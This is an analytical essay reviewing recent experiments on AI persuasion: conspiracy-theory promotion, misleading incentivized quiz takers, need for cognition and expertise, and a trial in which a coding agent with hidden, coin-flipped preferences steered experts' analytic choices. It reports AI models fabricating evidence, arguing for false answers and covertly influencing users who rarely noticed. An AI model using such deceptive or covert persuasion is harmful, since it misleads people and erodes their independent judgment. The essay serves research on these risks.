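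Slowing the AI down was the closest these researchers came to changing the number of claims experimentally, but it also changed the length of the messages and the time between them. An AI that answers instantly and at length may leave people little chance to think of objections, much as watching for X's on a screen did in the 1976 distraction experiment. Hackenburg and his coauthors raise this possibility, and if it is correct, part of the AI's lead comes from reducing elaboration.

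The number of claims does not fully explain the tie either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims well or done something else that the AI did not.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) hints that people respond to more than relevant information. In its game, a persuader tries to get a partner to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals' effects. In one version, the partner was a program that changed its choice only when shown facts relevant to its assigned preferences, which the persuader had to discover by asking. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance in this version. But when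 the partners were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, although the difference was statistically clear only when persuaders could see what their partners knew and wanted.

Moore and colleagues give people's cooperativeness and susceptibility to rhetoric as likely reasons. But cooperation can aid persuasion without involving a cue. A person may mention what she cares about and so help the persuader find a relevant argument, whereas the program never volunteered information.

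### Do false cases persuade less than true ones?

True conclusions usually have better evidence behind them, so we might expect people who weigh evidence to find them more convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91 percent of the theories false. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence on either side.

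The table shows how far the average participant moved toward the AI's side, and what share of the AI's supporting claims were false when it argued for the conspiracy.

| Model | Arguing for (points) | Arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
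| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Results varied among four newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further toward the theories than away from them. A fifth, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

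So there was no consistent truth advantage, the extra persuasive success of arguing for a true claim rather than a false one. This does not show that people were following cues, because an AI that can make up documents and witnesses can build a strong case, in the technical sense, for almost anything. In the experiments that let GPT-4o make things up, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

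The averages also don't show how many people changed their beliefs substantially. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The false case for the theory made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while the true case against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it. Perhaps a few people recognized decisive evidence, but they may also have found it easier to return to the official account than to commit to a conspiracy theory.

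The third row of the table provides the best evidence that the content of the claims mattered. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but had no clear effect on its success in debunking them. Some of the drop occurred because the model sometimes argued against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's. Its conversations were about as long as before, roughly 1,250 words, and contained about as many concrete claims, an average of 12.0 compared with 12.6. If people had been responding only to the quantity of facts, the effect should have fallen less.

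This comparison has limits. The people who talked with the accurate version of GPT-4o were recruited separately from those who talked with the standard version, and were about eleven years younger on average. The claim counts combine conversations for and against the theories. An AI that has to be accurate may also use less confident language, and confidence can be a cue. The model could still mislead people with true statements by picking out suggestive facts and omitting the context.

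In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-405B was no more persuasive when instructed to use fabricated information than when given the ordinary instruction to supply facts. However, the fabrication instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect whether false claims help or hurt persuasion.

### Misleading people who have money at stake

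In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with verifiable answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

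Participants gave the answer Claude recommended 89 percent of the time when that answer was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The gap partly reflects what participants could answer on their own, since people who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. In a second experiment, the corresponding changes for DeepSeek v3 were a gain of 8 points and a loss of 17.5.

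This comparison also depends on the measure. Without any persuasion, about 30 percent of answers would have been wrong, and Claude corrected the equivalent of 41 percent of them (12.2 ÷ 29.8). About 70 percent would have been right, and Claude turned the equivalent of 22 percent of them wrong (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By that measure, truthful persuasion was more effective. But many people with wrong answers were guessing, while many with right answers knew them, and people who are guessing are easier to persuade in any direction.

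The quiz takers seem to have checked Claude's arguments against what they knew, and then used its record to judge advice they could not check. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right ones barely changed. After participants had held firmly to a correct answer against Claude's advice, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent.

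Liu and his coauthors also looked for cues in the wording and found that Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally," than the human persuaders did. People complied more with persuaders who used more of these words, but the researchers caution that the words may only accompany some other feature of the text. In the 2026 contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI won while using fewer of these words than its human rivals, so they do not explain its advantage there.

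### Does conversation make people think harder?

If AI persuades through the central route, it should be more persuasive when people engage more deeply with good arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them directly. The rest had a "motivational interview," in which GPT-4 offered no new arguments and asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons for changing their minds.

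The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument each moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear differences among them. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected the interview to work best and the generic message to work worst.

This appears to contradict the finding in *Science* that conversation beats a static message, but Argyle and her coauthors could easily have missed an advantage of that size. The gains in *Science* were 41 and 52 percent, which on a 3-point effect would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle's team could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. The experiments also differed in what the conversation added. When Argyle's team summarized the core argument of each message and conversation in a sentence, the content was much the same across conditions.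 In the *Science* experiments, a model could use several turns to bring up facts that did not fit into 200 words. Conversation may therefore help mainly because it makes room for more information.

The experiment tests elaboration only indirectly. Argyle and her coauthors used conversation to make people think but did not measure how much thinking people did, and some who only read the message may have thought about it just as hard. Extra thought should also increase persuasion only when the arguments are strong, and the researchers did not have GPT-4 make weak ones for comparison. The interview did poorly, which does suggest that encouraging people to think is less persuasive than giving them something new to think about.

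### How long the change lasts

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes last longer when people form them by weighing arguments. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. This rules out the possibility that they had only briefly agreed to please the researchers, but the model does not predict how much of an effect should remain after persuasion by either arguments or cues.

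In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the contest with expert humans, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

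The AI's effect did not appear to fade faster than that of the slower human persuaders, as it might have if the AI had succeeded by overwhelming people before they could think. At the follow-up, the AI had kept about 14 percent of its effect (margin of error 3 to 26 percent) and the humans about 5 percent (0 to 26 percent). These estimates are very imprecise, so the follow-up gives little reason to think that the two kinds of persuasion worked differently.

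*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, argues that conversation can change attitudes lastingly because it makes people process arguments actively. In the first experiment, 632 Americans either exchanged a few messages with GPT-3.5 about legalizing the sale of kidneys or, in the control group, wrote a paragraph giving their own view. The thesis reports that after 18 weeks the chatbot group was still 0.32 points more favorable than at the start on a nine-point scale, while the control group was 0.04 points less favorable. However, the difference between the groups was statistically clear only immediately and one week after the conversation. With only about 350 people remaining at 18 weeks, the gap at that point could be a real lasting effect or chance.

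A second experiment, with GPT-4o, found no clear difference from the control group even after one week. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more, but those who remembered the arguments better had not, as in the 1981 exam experiment. This does not particularly support the central route. However, according to the theory, lasting change comes from people's own thoughts about the arguments, which they may remember after forgetting the arguments.

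None of these follow-ups compared people who had thought hard about a message with people who had not. Without that comparison, a lasting effect could mean people weighed the arguments, and a fading effect could mean they forgot the arguments or later heard the other side.

The theory also predicts that carefully formed attitudes will resist attack. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had heard an AI promote a conspiracy theory a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Beliefs built on invented evidence were evidently easy to correct within minutes, which the theory would not predict if people had reasoned their way to them. But the correction was a severe test, because participants learned that the AI might have deceived them and then heard a detailed case from a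 persuasive opponent before they had time to settle into their new belief. The researchers did not check on participants weeks later, so it is unknown whether the correction lasted.

Costello and his coauthors found a sharper contrast when they asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against the theories changed what people were willing to post far more than conversations for them did, even though both had changed private beliefs by similar amounts. The difference was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side, so it probably didn't arise because the true arguments produced firmer attitudes, which should predict behavior better. People may have been worried about embarrassing themselves in public.

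### An experiment that would tell the readings apart

Researchers could separate the two readings by varying the number and quality of an AI's claims independently, as Petty and Cacioppo did with written arguments in 1984. The AI would make either 5 claims or 25. In half of the conversations the claims would be ones that careful readers had found convincing in a pretest, and in the other half they would be true but feeble or barely relevant. Every message would have the same length and arrive after the same delay, with neutral background material filling out the conversations that had fewer claims. The two readings predict different results only for the weak claims:

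| | 20 more strong claims | 20 more weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| If people weigh the claims | More persuasion | No more persuasion, or less |
| If people go by the number of claims | More persuasion | More persuasion |

The existing experiments mostly resemble the left-hand column. To make a good case, the models added claims that sounded convincing, and both readings predict that this will persuade people.

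Researchers could test this by distracting some participants at random. Distraction should shrink the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak claims if people normally weigh them, but change little if people already go by how many there are. A follow-up a month later could compare how long the change lasted in distracted and undistracted participants.

The same experiment could test whether one well-chosen claim accounts for most of the persuasion. Participants would rate a list of claims on several issues, and the AI would later give some participants only the claim that people with similar ratings had found most convincing. If that claim moved them nearly as far as 25 claims did, a long list would persuade mainly because it is likely to include a claim that convinces the person.

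## Are people who enjoy thinking harder for AI to persuade?

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, is the trait in the elaboration likelihood model most directly linked to careful thinking. Two studies from 2026 measured it in people who talked with AI, with opposite results. In one, American students who enjoyed thinking were less likely to give up their answers to physics and logic questions. In the other, Italian adults with a higher need for cognition reported that conversations on subjects such as climate change had changed their opinions more.

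Either result fits the model, in which careful thinkers can be easier or harder to persuade than other people, depending on how good the arguments are.

### Reasoning questions with right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and drops it into the pool (it goes down). The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and students in the first two experiments got 49 percent right, about the score expected from guessing.

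Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for, which could be true or false, and told it that lying was allowed. The advisor supported the participant's own answer in two of the first four conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's answer.

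The experiments were mainly about trust, so the researchers also varied how often the advisor was right. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and students in the second did not. The third experiment randomly assigned students to learn the correct answers or not, and gave about half of them a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of a conversation. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors.

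Jones and colleagues measured persuasion by whether participants ended up choosing the advisor's answer and by how far their confidence moved toward it, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The 671 students in the first three experiments also filled in a questionnaire meant to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Its ten subscales include need for cognition, self-control, premeditation (thinking before acting) and attitude toward advertising. Across the three experiments, when the AI disagreed with the student, a student one standard deviation higher in need for cognition was 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer and moved 3.6 points less in confidence. The total score also predicted persuasion, but only weakly. Each standard deviation higher in general susceptibility went with a 3.9-point higher chance of adopting the AI's answer and 3.0 points more movement in confidence.

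If none of the ten subscales were related to persuasion, and they were independent of one another, there would still be a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. After a correction for this, the link between need for cognition and confidence was still statistically significant (*p* = .009), while the link between need for cognition and adopting the AI's answer narrowly missed significance (*p* = .054). Premeditation and attitude toward advertising showed weaker links that were not significant after the correction.

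The relationship is therefore probably real, but it is small, and the 3.9-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. When students in the first two experiments discussed the question they felt least sure of, GPT-4.5 persuaded them 84 percent of the time. Only about one person in forty scores as high as two standard deviations above average in need for cognition, and on these figures GPT-4.5 would still have persuaded someone at that level about three-quarters of the time.

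### Why thoughtful students gave in less often

The researchers suggest that resisting GPT-4.5 required students to follow fluent, fact-filled arguments and work out what was wrong with them, and that students who dislike thinking were less willing to do this. The elaboration likelihood model would give the same explanation. But the students took part for course credit, and nobody paid them for right answers. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. A student who wanted to finish quickly could pick whatever answer the AI had just given, much as people in the "cognitive surrender" experiments often followed an AI's wrong answer. Such a student would probably also report disliking mental effort. Students who dislike thinking would then follow the AI more often, even if all the students who did examine the arguments judged them alike.

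A student who answers carelessly may also change their answer the second time without being persuaded. A control group that answered twice without advice would have shown how often this happens at each level of need for cognition. The researchers adjusted for the students' initial confidence, which partly addresses the problem because people who are guessing change their answers more.

The pooled analysis also appears to include the students who received only a one-line hint and so had no arguments to examine. If need for cognition predicted their answers too, it was predicting how readily they deferred to an AI, not how well they found flaws in arguments.

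### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

The contrary result comes from the Talk2AI project. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who talked with an AI once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model) throughout. Before each ten-turn conversation, participants answered six items on need for cognition, along with questions about their personality and their trust in language models.

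Afterward, they used sliders to rate how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity. People who reported more opinion change tended to trust language models more, be more agreeable and extraverted, and have a higher need for cognition. Trust was the strongest predictor. Carrillo and colleagues found the same general pattern with two statistical methods, a machine-learning model that searched 58 possible predictors and a more conventional regression. Since both methods used the same 770 people, their agreement does not rule out chance. The main text gives no figure for need for cognition, so it is hard to say how much this trait mattered.

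Participants' conviction in their initial arguments hardly changed over the four weeks. Most people who first rated their conviction at the high end of the slider continued to do so.

### Reported change and actual change

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact wording of the slider question about opinion change: "How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic". Participants did not rate their attitude before the first conversation, so nobody can check their answers against a measured shift. The question also doesn't specify a direction, so someone who became more opposed to what the AI had said could truthfully report a large change.

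The software secretly added a request to the participant's first message, asking the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. The models had no side to argue for, and a person might respond by dropping a bad argument and keeping the conclusion. In an example printed in the paper, one participant rated their conviction in the initial arguments at 100 out of 100 and their opinion change at 50. People who enjoy thinking may get more out of this kind of criticism, or they may just be more willing to say that a discussion gave them something to think about. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the answers as a "subjective sense of having been influenced" and not as lasting changes of belief.

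Students in the American experiments had to choose between two answers before and after the conversation, which showed whether they switched. These experiments are therefore the better evidence about persuasion, despite the doubts about effort.

The wording of the questionnaires may also explain some of the disagreement, because some people tend to agree with any statement. In Talk2AI, the researchers' analysis split the six need-for-cognition items into two groups. Agreeing with the four items in one group means enjoying thought ("I prefer complex problems over simple ones"), and agreeing with the two in the other means disliking it ("Thinking is not my idea of fun"). The researchers interpret the groups as seeking out mental effort and persisting with it, but a habit of agreeing would also split the items by their wording. In the American students' questionnaire, all of the need-for-cognition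 items are worded so that agreeing means disliking thought, such as a preference for tasks that take little thought.

So a person who readily agrees with things would have seemed to enjoy thinking on four of the six Italian items and to dislike it in the United States. In both places, that person might also have readily agreed with an AI, or reported doing so. This habit could produce opposite results without any difference in how people weigh arguments. It probably doesn't fully explain the American experiments, because it should have affected the other subscales as well, and need for cognition stood out from them. It is harder to rule out in the Italian study, where participants reported their opinion change on a slider.

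Talk2AI had no control group, so it cannot support the claim in its title that language models persuade "only" susceptible people. People who enjoy thinking might report as much opinion change after four weeks of reading about climate change or talking about it with a friend.

### Could both results be right?

Even if the Italian participants changed their minds as much as they reported, both studies could be correct if the share of strong arguments differed between them. In the invented example from the first section, careful thinkers move less than other people when 40 percent of the arguments are strong (4.8 points versus 5.8), but more when 80 percent are strong (9.6 versus 6.6).

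The two studies differ roughly as this explanation requires. I estimate from the design that GPT-4.5 defended the wrong answer in about 60 percent of the cases where it disagreed with a student.

 

The models in these experiments made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when they argued for a false answer, and in 7 percent when they argued for a true one. People can also catch such statements when the question is about a canoe, because someone willing to think about floating objects can work out the answer without looking anything up.

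In Talk2AI, the models could say what they normally would about climate change or health misinformation. An automated classifier found logical fallacies in 14.5 percent of their messages and 17 percent of the participants' messages, so most of the models' messages contained no obvious error of reasoning. This is weak evidence that their arguments were good, because the classifier worked on English translations of the Italian text and an argument without fallacies can still be unconvincing.

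The weak point in this explanation is its assumption that false arguments are weak. Argument quality, in the technical sense, depends on how careful readers respond. When students were unsure of their answers, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of false answers about as often as true ones. The explanation could still hold only if students who enjoyed thinking saw through the false arguments more often than the others did, and Jones and colleagues do not report whether they did. Their analysis adjusts for whether the AI was telling the truth, which allows average persuasion to differ between true and false answers but assumes that need for cognition has the same effect on both.

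The total susceptibility score clearly predicted switching only in the third experiment. In that experiment, the final question was always one that the student had answered correctly and with confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The clearer result probably reflects the larger sample rather than this design, because the estimates from the other two experiments were of similar size and the third had more than three times as many participants as either of them.

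The Italian result is also a little surprising under the model. A trait like need for cognition should matter most when people can choose how much effort to make, and participants in Talk2AI had less choice than usual. They had to write at least 50 words about their position before the AI replied. The website then offered them ready-made challenges, such as asking whether the AI was sure, and kept them talking for ten turns. If these measures made nearly everyone think, differences between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't should have shrunk.

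### Open-minded and rational thinkers

People who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it or willing to change their minds. A person could love complicated problems and put all their effort into defending what they already believe. Psychologists call the willingness to seriously consider evidence against one's own beliefs "actively open-minded thinking."

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used data from their experiment published in 2024 to examine this trait in people who had talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. About 12 days after the conversation, participants answered six questions about open-mindedness, such as whether what a person believes to be true matters more than the evidence against it. Because they answered afterward, any link between open-mindedness and persuasion could run in either direction. Someone who has just given up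 a conspiracy theory because of the evidence may well say they follow the evidence.

The new experiments in the same paper, which involved 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, come closer to varying argument quality. In the first, GPT-4 tried to talk people out of their theory under several conditions. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or cutting the length of the AI's replies by about half. Only instructing the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning greatly weakened the effect, though the AI still told people that the theory was false.

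According to the elaboration likelihood model, removing the evidence from the AI's arguments should matter most to people who think carefully. They should be easier than other people to talk out of a false theory when the AI gives evidence, and harder when it doesn't. Costello and colleagues could not test this because their measure of open-mindedness came from the 2024 participants, who had all heard the version with evidence.

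Sheen tried something similar with GPT-3.5 in the experiment on kidney sales. Some participants heard arguments about the good of society or moral duty, which Sheen classed as rational, and others heard emotional appeals or stories, which Sheen classed as intuitive. Participants also completed a questionnaire on whether they make decisions by reasoning or intuition. People with a more rational style did not respond noticeably better to the rational arguments (a correlation of 0.10), and people with a more intuitive style did not respond better to the intuitive ones (−0.04).

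With about 250 people in each comparison, the true correlation for the rational arguments could be anywhere from roughly −0.02 to 0.22, so a modest effect is still possible. The test also compared kinds of argument, not their quality. A careful thinker may find a story about a patient who dies waiting for a kidney a better reason to change the law than a calculation of lives saved.

### The missing test

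No experiment with conversational AI appears to have varied the quality of the arguments and tested whether its effect depends on need for cognition. For now, the claim that people who enjoy thinking are harder for AI to persuade is based on one small association among students, and in most of their conversations, the AI was allowed to lie.

The data from the American experiments are public, so researchers could start by checking whether need for cognition reduced persuasion more when GPT-4.5 argued for false answers than when it argued for true ones. If students who enjoy thinking were examining the arguments, they should have resisted mainly the false answers, and might even have accepted the true ones more readily. If they were just less inclined to copy the AI's answer, the trait should have reduced persuasion equally in both cases.

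The comparison would probably be too imprecise to answer the question. The overall effect is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Comparing two equal halves of the conversations would double the standard error to about 2.8. The researchers would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 8 points per standard deviation, twice the size of the overall effect. A new experiment could do better by using arguments that careful readers had already rated as strong or weak, since a false answer with a clever defense makes the contrast between strong and weak arguments less clear.

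## Do expertise and confidence protect people?

Enjoying thinking offers limited protection to someone who knows too little to spot a bad argument. In the elaboration likelihood model, knowledge of a subject is part of what enables people to weigh arguments, so experts should be good at rejecting weak ones. Confidence is different from expertise, because people can be sure of a wrong answer and experts often know enough to be unsure. Chaiken's model implies that confidence reduces scrutiny, because people stop thinking once they feel sure enough.

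In 2026 experiments with AI, confidence gave some protection against persuasion, mainly to people who were right. Expertise gave less protection than one might expect, at least on questions with more than one defensible answer.

### Sure and right, or sure and wrong

Jones and colleagues ran experiments in which an AI argued for true or false answers to reasoning questions, and asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who claimed more expertise in a field were slightly more accurate and more confident on its questions, but they were no harder to persuade (*p* = .40). This is weak evidence about physicists, because only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced" and 19 percent were "none." A rating for physics as a whole is also only a rough measure of whether someone understands a specific problem, such as what happens when a rock falls out of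 a canoe.

Confidence in the particular answer did predict resistance in all four experiments, but how strongly depended on whether the answer was right. The table gives estimates of how often GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 persuaded people who disagreed with it, based on 677 conversations.

| Confidence in first answer | First answer right, AI argues for the wrong one | First answer wrong, AI argues for the right one |
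|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

The truth advantage, which is the difference between the two columns, grows from about 1 point at 50 percent confidence to about 17 points at 90 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from people who were right. Among people who were wrong, the drop from 83 to 77 percent could be due to chance.

So confident people were not just stubborn. Someone who is sure of a right answer probably knows something that conflicts with the AI's argument against it, while someone who is sure of a wrong answer hears an argument that holds up when they examine it. The truth advantage also did not appear when students saw only a one-line hint, which suggests they needed to hear the AI's reasons to find fault with them. GPT-4.5 occasionally gave up a false position during the conversation, but leaving out those conversations slightly strengthened the link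 between confidence and the truth advantage.

Few answers had this protection. People were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those were wrong, so about 12 percent of all initial answers were both confident and right. The questions were deliberately difficult, so confident answers are probably right more often on more familiar subjects.

At the rates in the bottom row of the table, even confident people's accuracy would depend mostly on which side the AI took. Suppose 100 people each give a confident answer, and 55 of them are right. An AI that always argued for the wrong answer would persuade 33 of those 55 to change their answer, leaving 22 people with the right one. An AI that always argued for the right answer would correct about 35 of the other 45, bringing the total to about 90.

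People can also get their confidence from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and could always decline to answer. When the advice was available, people almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Someone who has already asked an AI about a subject may therefore start the next conversation very confident in a false answer, and resist correction because of it.

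### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The questions in those experiments had right answers, but many questions in professional work do not. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that experts often have several reasonable options and choose among them based on experience and values. The paper examines whether experts still make these choices themselves when they work with an AI agent, a program that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running the code for a statistical analysis.

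Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much a voluntary advisory program raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity.

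Each analyst had to make four analytical choices before reaching a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method | Compare farms' productivity, with statistical adjustments | Compare changes in productivity over time |
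| Farms covered | All members | Only farms in the program |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the program | Expand it |

Each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版"思想钢印"！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial.

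A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to make the best honest case for its option, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Without any influence from the agent, that figure would have been about 50 percent, because a coin flip determined which option the agent supported. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it than when it supported the alternative.

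Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent opposed them, 53 points more often than when it agreed with them. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial from KIberblick, reports that the agent gave its opinion before the analyst did in 77 percent of the decisions, so the 60 percent figure is probably based on few cases. Analysts who had stated a preference were not necessarily sure of it, so the result does not contradict the finding that confidence protects people.

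The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its support for expanding or ending the program shifted recommendations by 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = .069), and the true effect could plausibly be between zero and about twice that size. However, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the program, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the recommendation without arguing for it, by influencing the choices that produced the estimate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the 82 percent is imprecise because it is based on at most 50 recommendations.

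Afterward, 52 percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them had guessed that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. Analysts who followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

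The 15 percent figure does not prove that the other analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and a person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason without saying who made it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read these explanations would have seen little sign that most of the choices traced back to a coin flip.

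### Did more experienced analysts resist better?

Research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. But 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Their self-rated skill also varied little. 新智元 reports that 90 percent rated themselves proficient or expert, which leaves about five people to compare with the rest. Their experience varied more, with almost a third having worked in analysis for two years or less.

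Experience might provide some protection that the trial missed. If the analysts split evenly by experience, each group would have made 100 of the 200 analytical choices. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference in how often the groups followed the agent would be about 10 percentage points, or more if the same person's choices tended to be similar. The difference would have had to be at least about 14 points, such as 93 percent in one group and 79 percent in the other, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The trial would almost certainly have detected an effect that brought experienced analysts' rate of following the agent close to 50 percent.

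The trial also had no novices, so it cannot show that experts are as easy to influence as other people. The analysts were experts in statistical methods but new to farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have had a firm opinion about whether to measure yield by cost or by area.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or code in 55 percent of their analyses, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The agent may not explain the difference, because this group was self-selected and 55 percent of 11 is only 6 people. But if the agent did prevent errors, an analyst who resisted all of its advice would have done worse work.

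### When several answers are defensible

Experts protect themselves from bad advice mainly by noticing mistakes. In the Anthropic trial, neither option was a mistake and the agent argued honestly for its option, so a colleague who checked the analysis for errors would have found nothing wrong with either choice.

Knowledge may even have made the agent's advice easier to accept. An expert knows that many good analysts use yield per hectare, while a novice might worry that it is the wrong measure. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that knowledgeable people will respond to strong arguments, and the agent had a strong argument for whichever option the coin selected. KIberblick reports that the agent usually left out why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The analysts could have thought of those reasons themselves or asked for them, but in 39 percent of the decisions they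 neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Many of the experts may have had no preference to defend. Even when experts form an opinion on a question like this, it may not be stable. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found that researchers' ratings of the same idea change over time. An expert whose opinion might be different in a week has little reason to resist a good argument today. Forming a view before hearing the advice may help. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers who recorded their own judgment first were less likely to follow bad recommendations.

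Letting an agent choose between two reasonable options may do no harm in a single analysis, but it becomes harmful when many experts use the same agent. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. If 20 analysts each followed it, their results would agree, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. The analysts would no longer show the disagreement that normally reveals when a conclusion depends on debatable choices.

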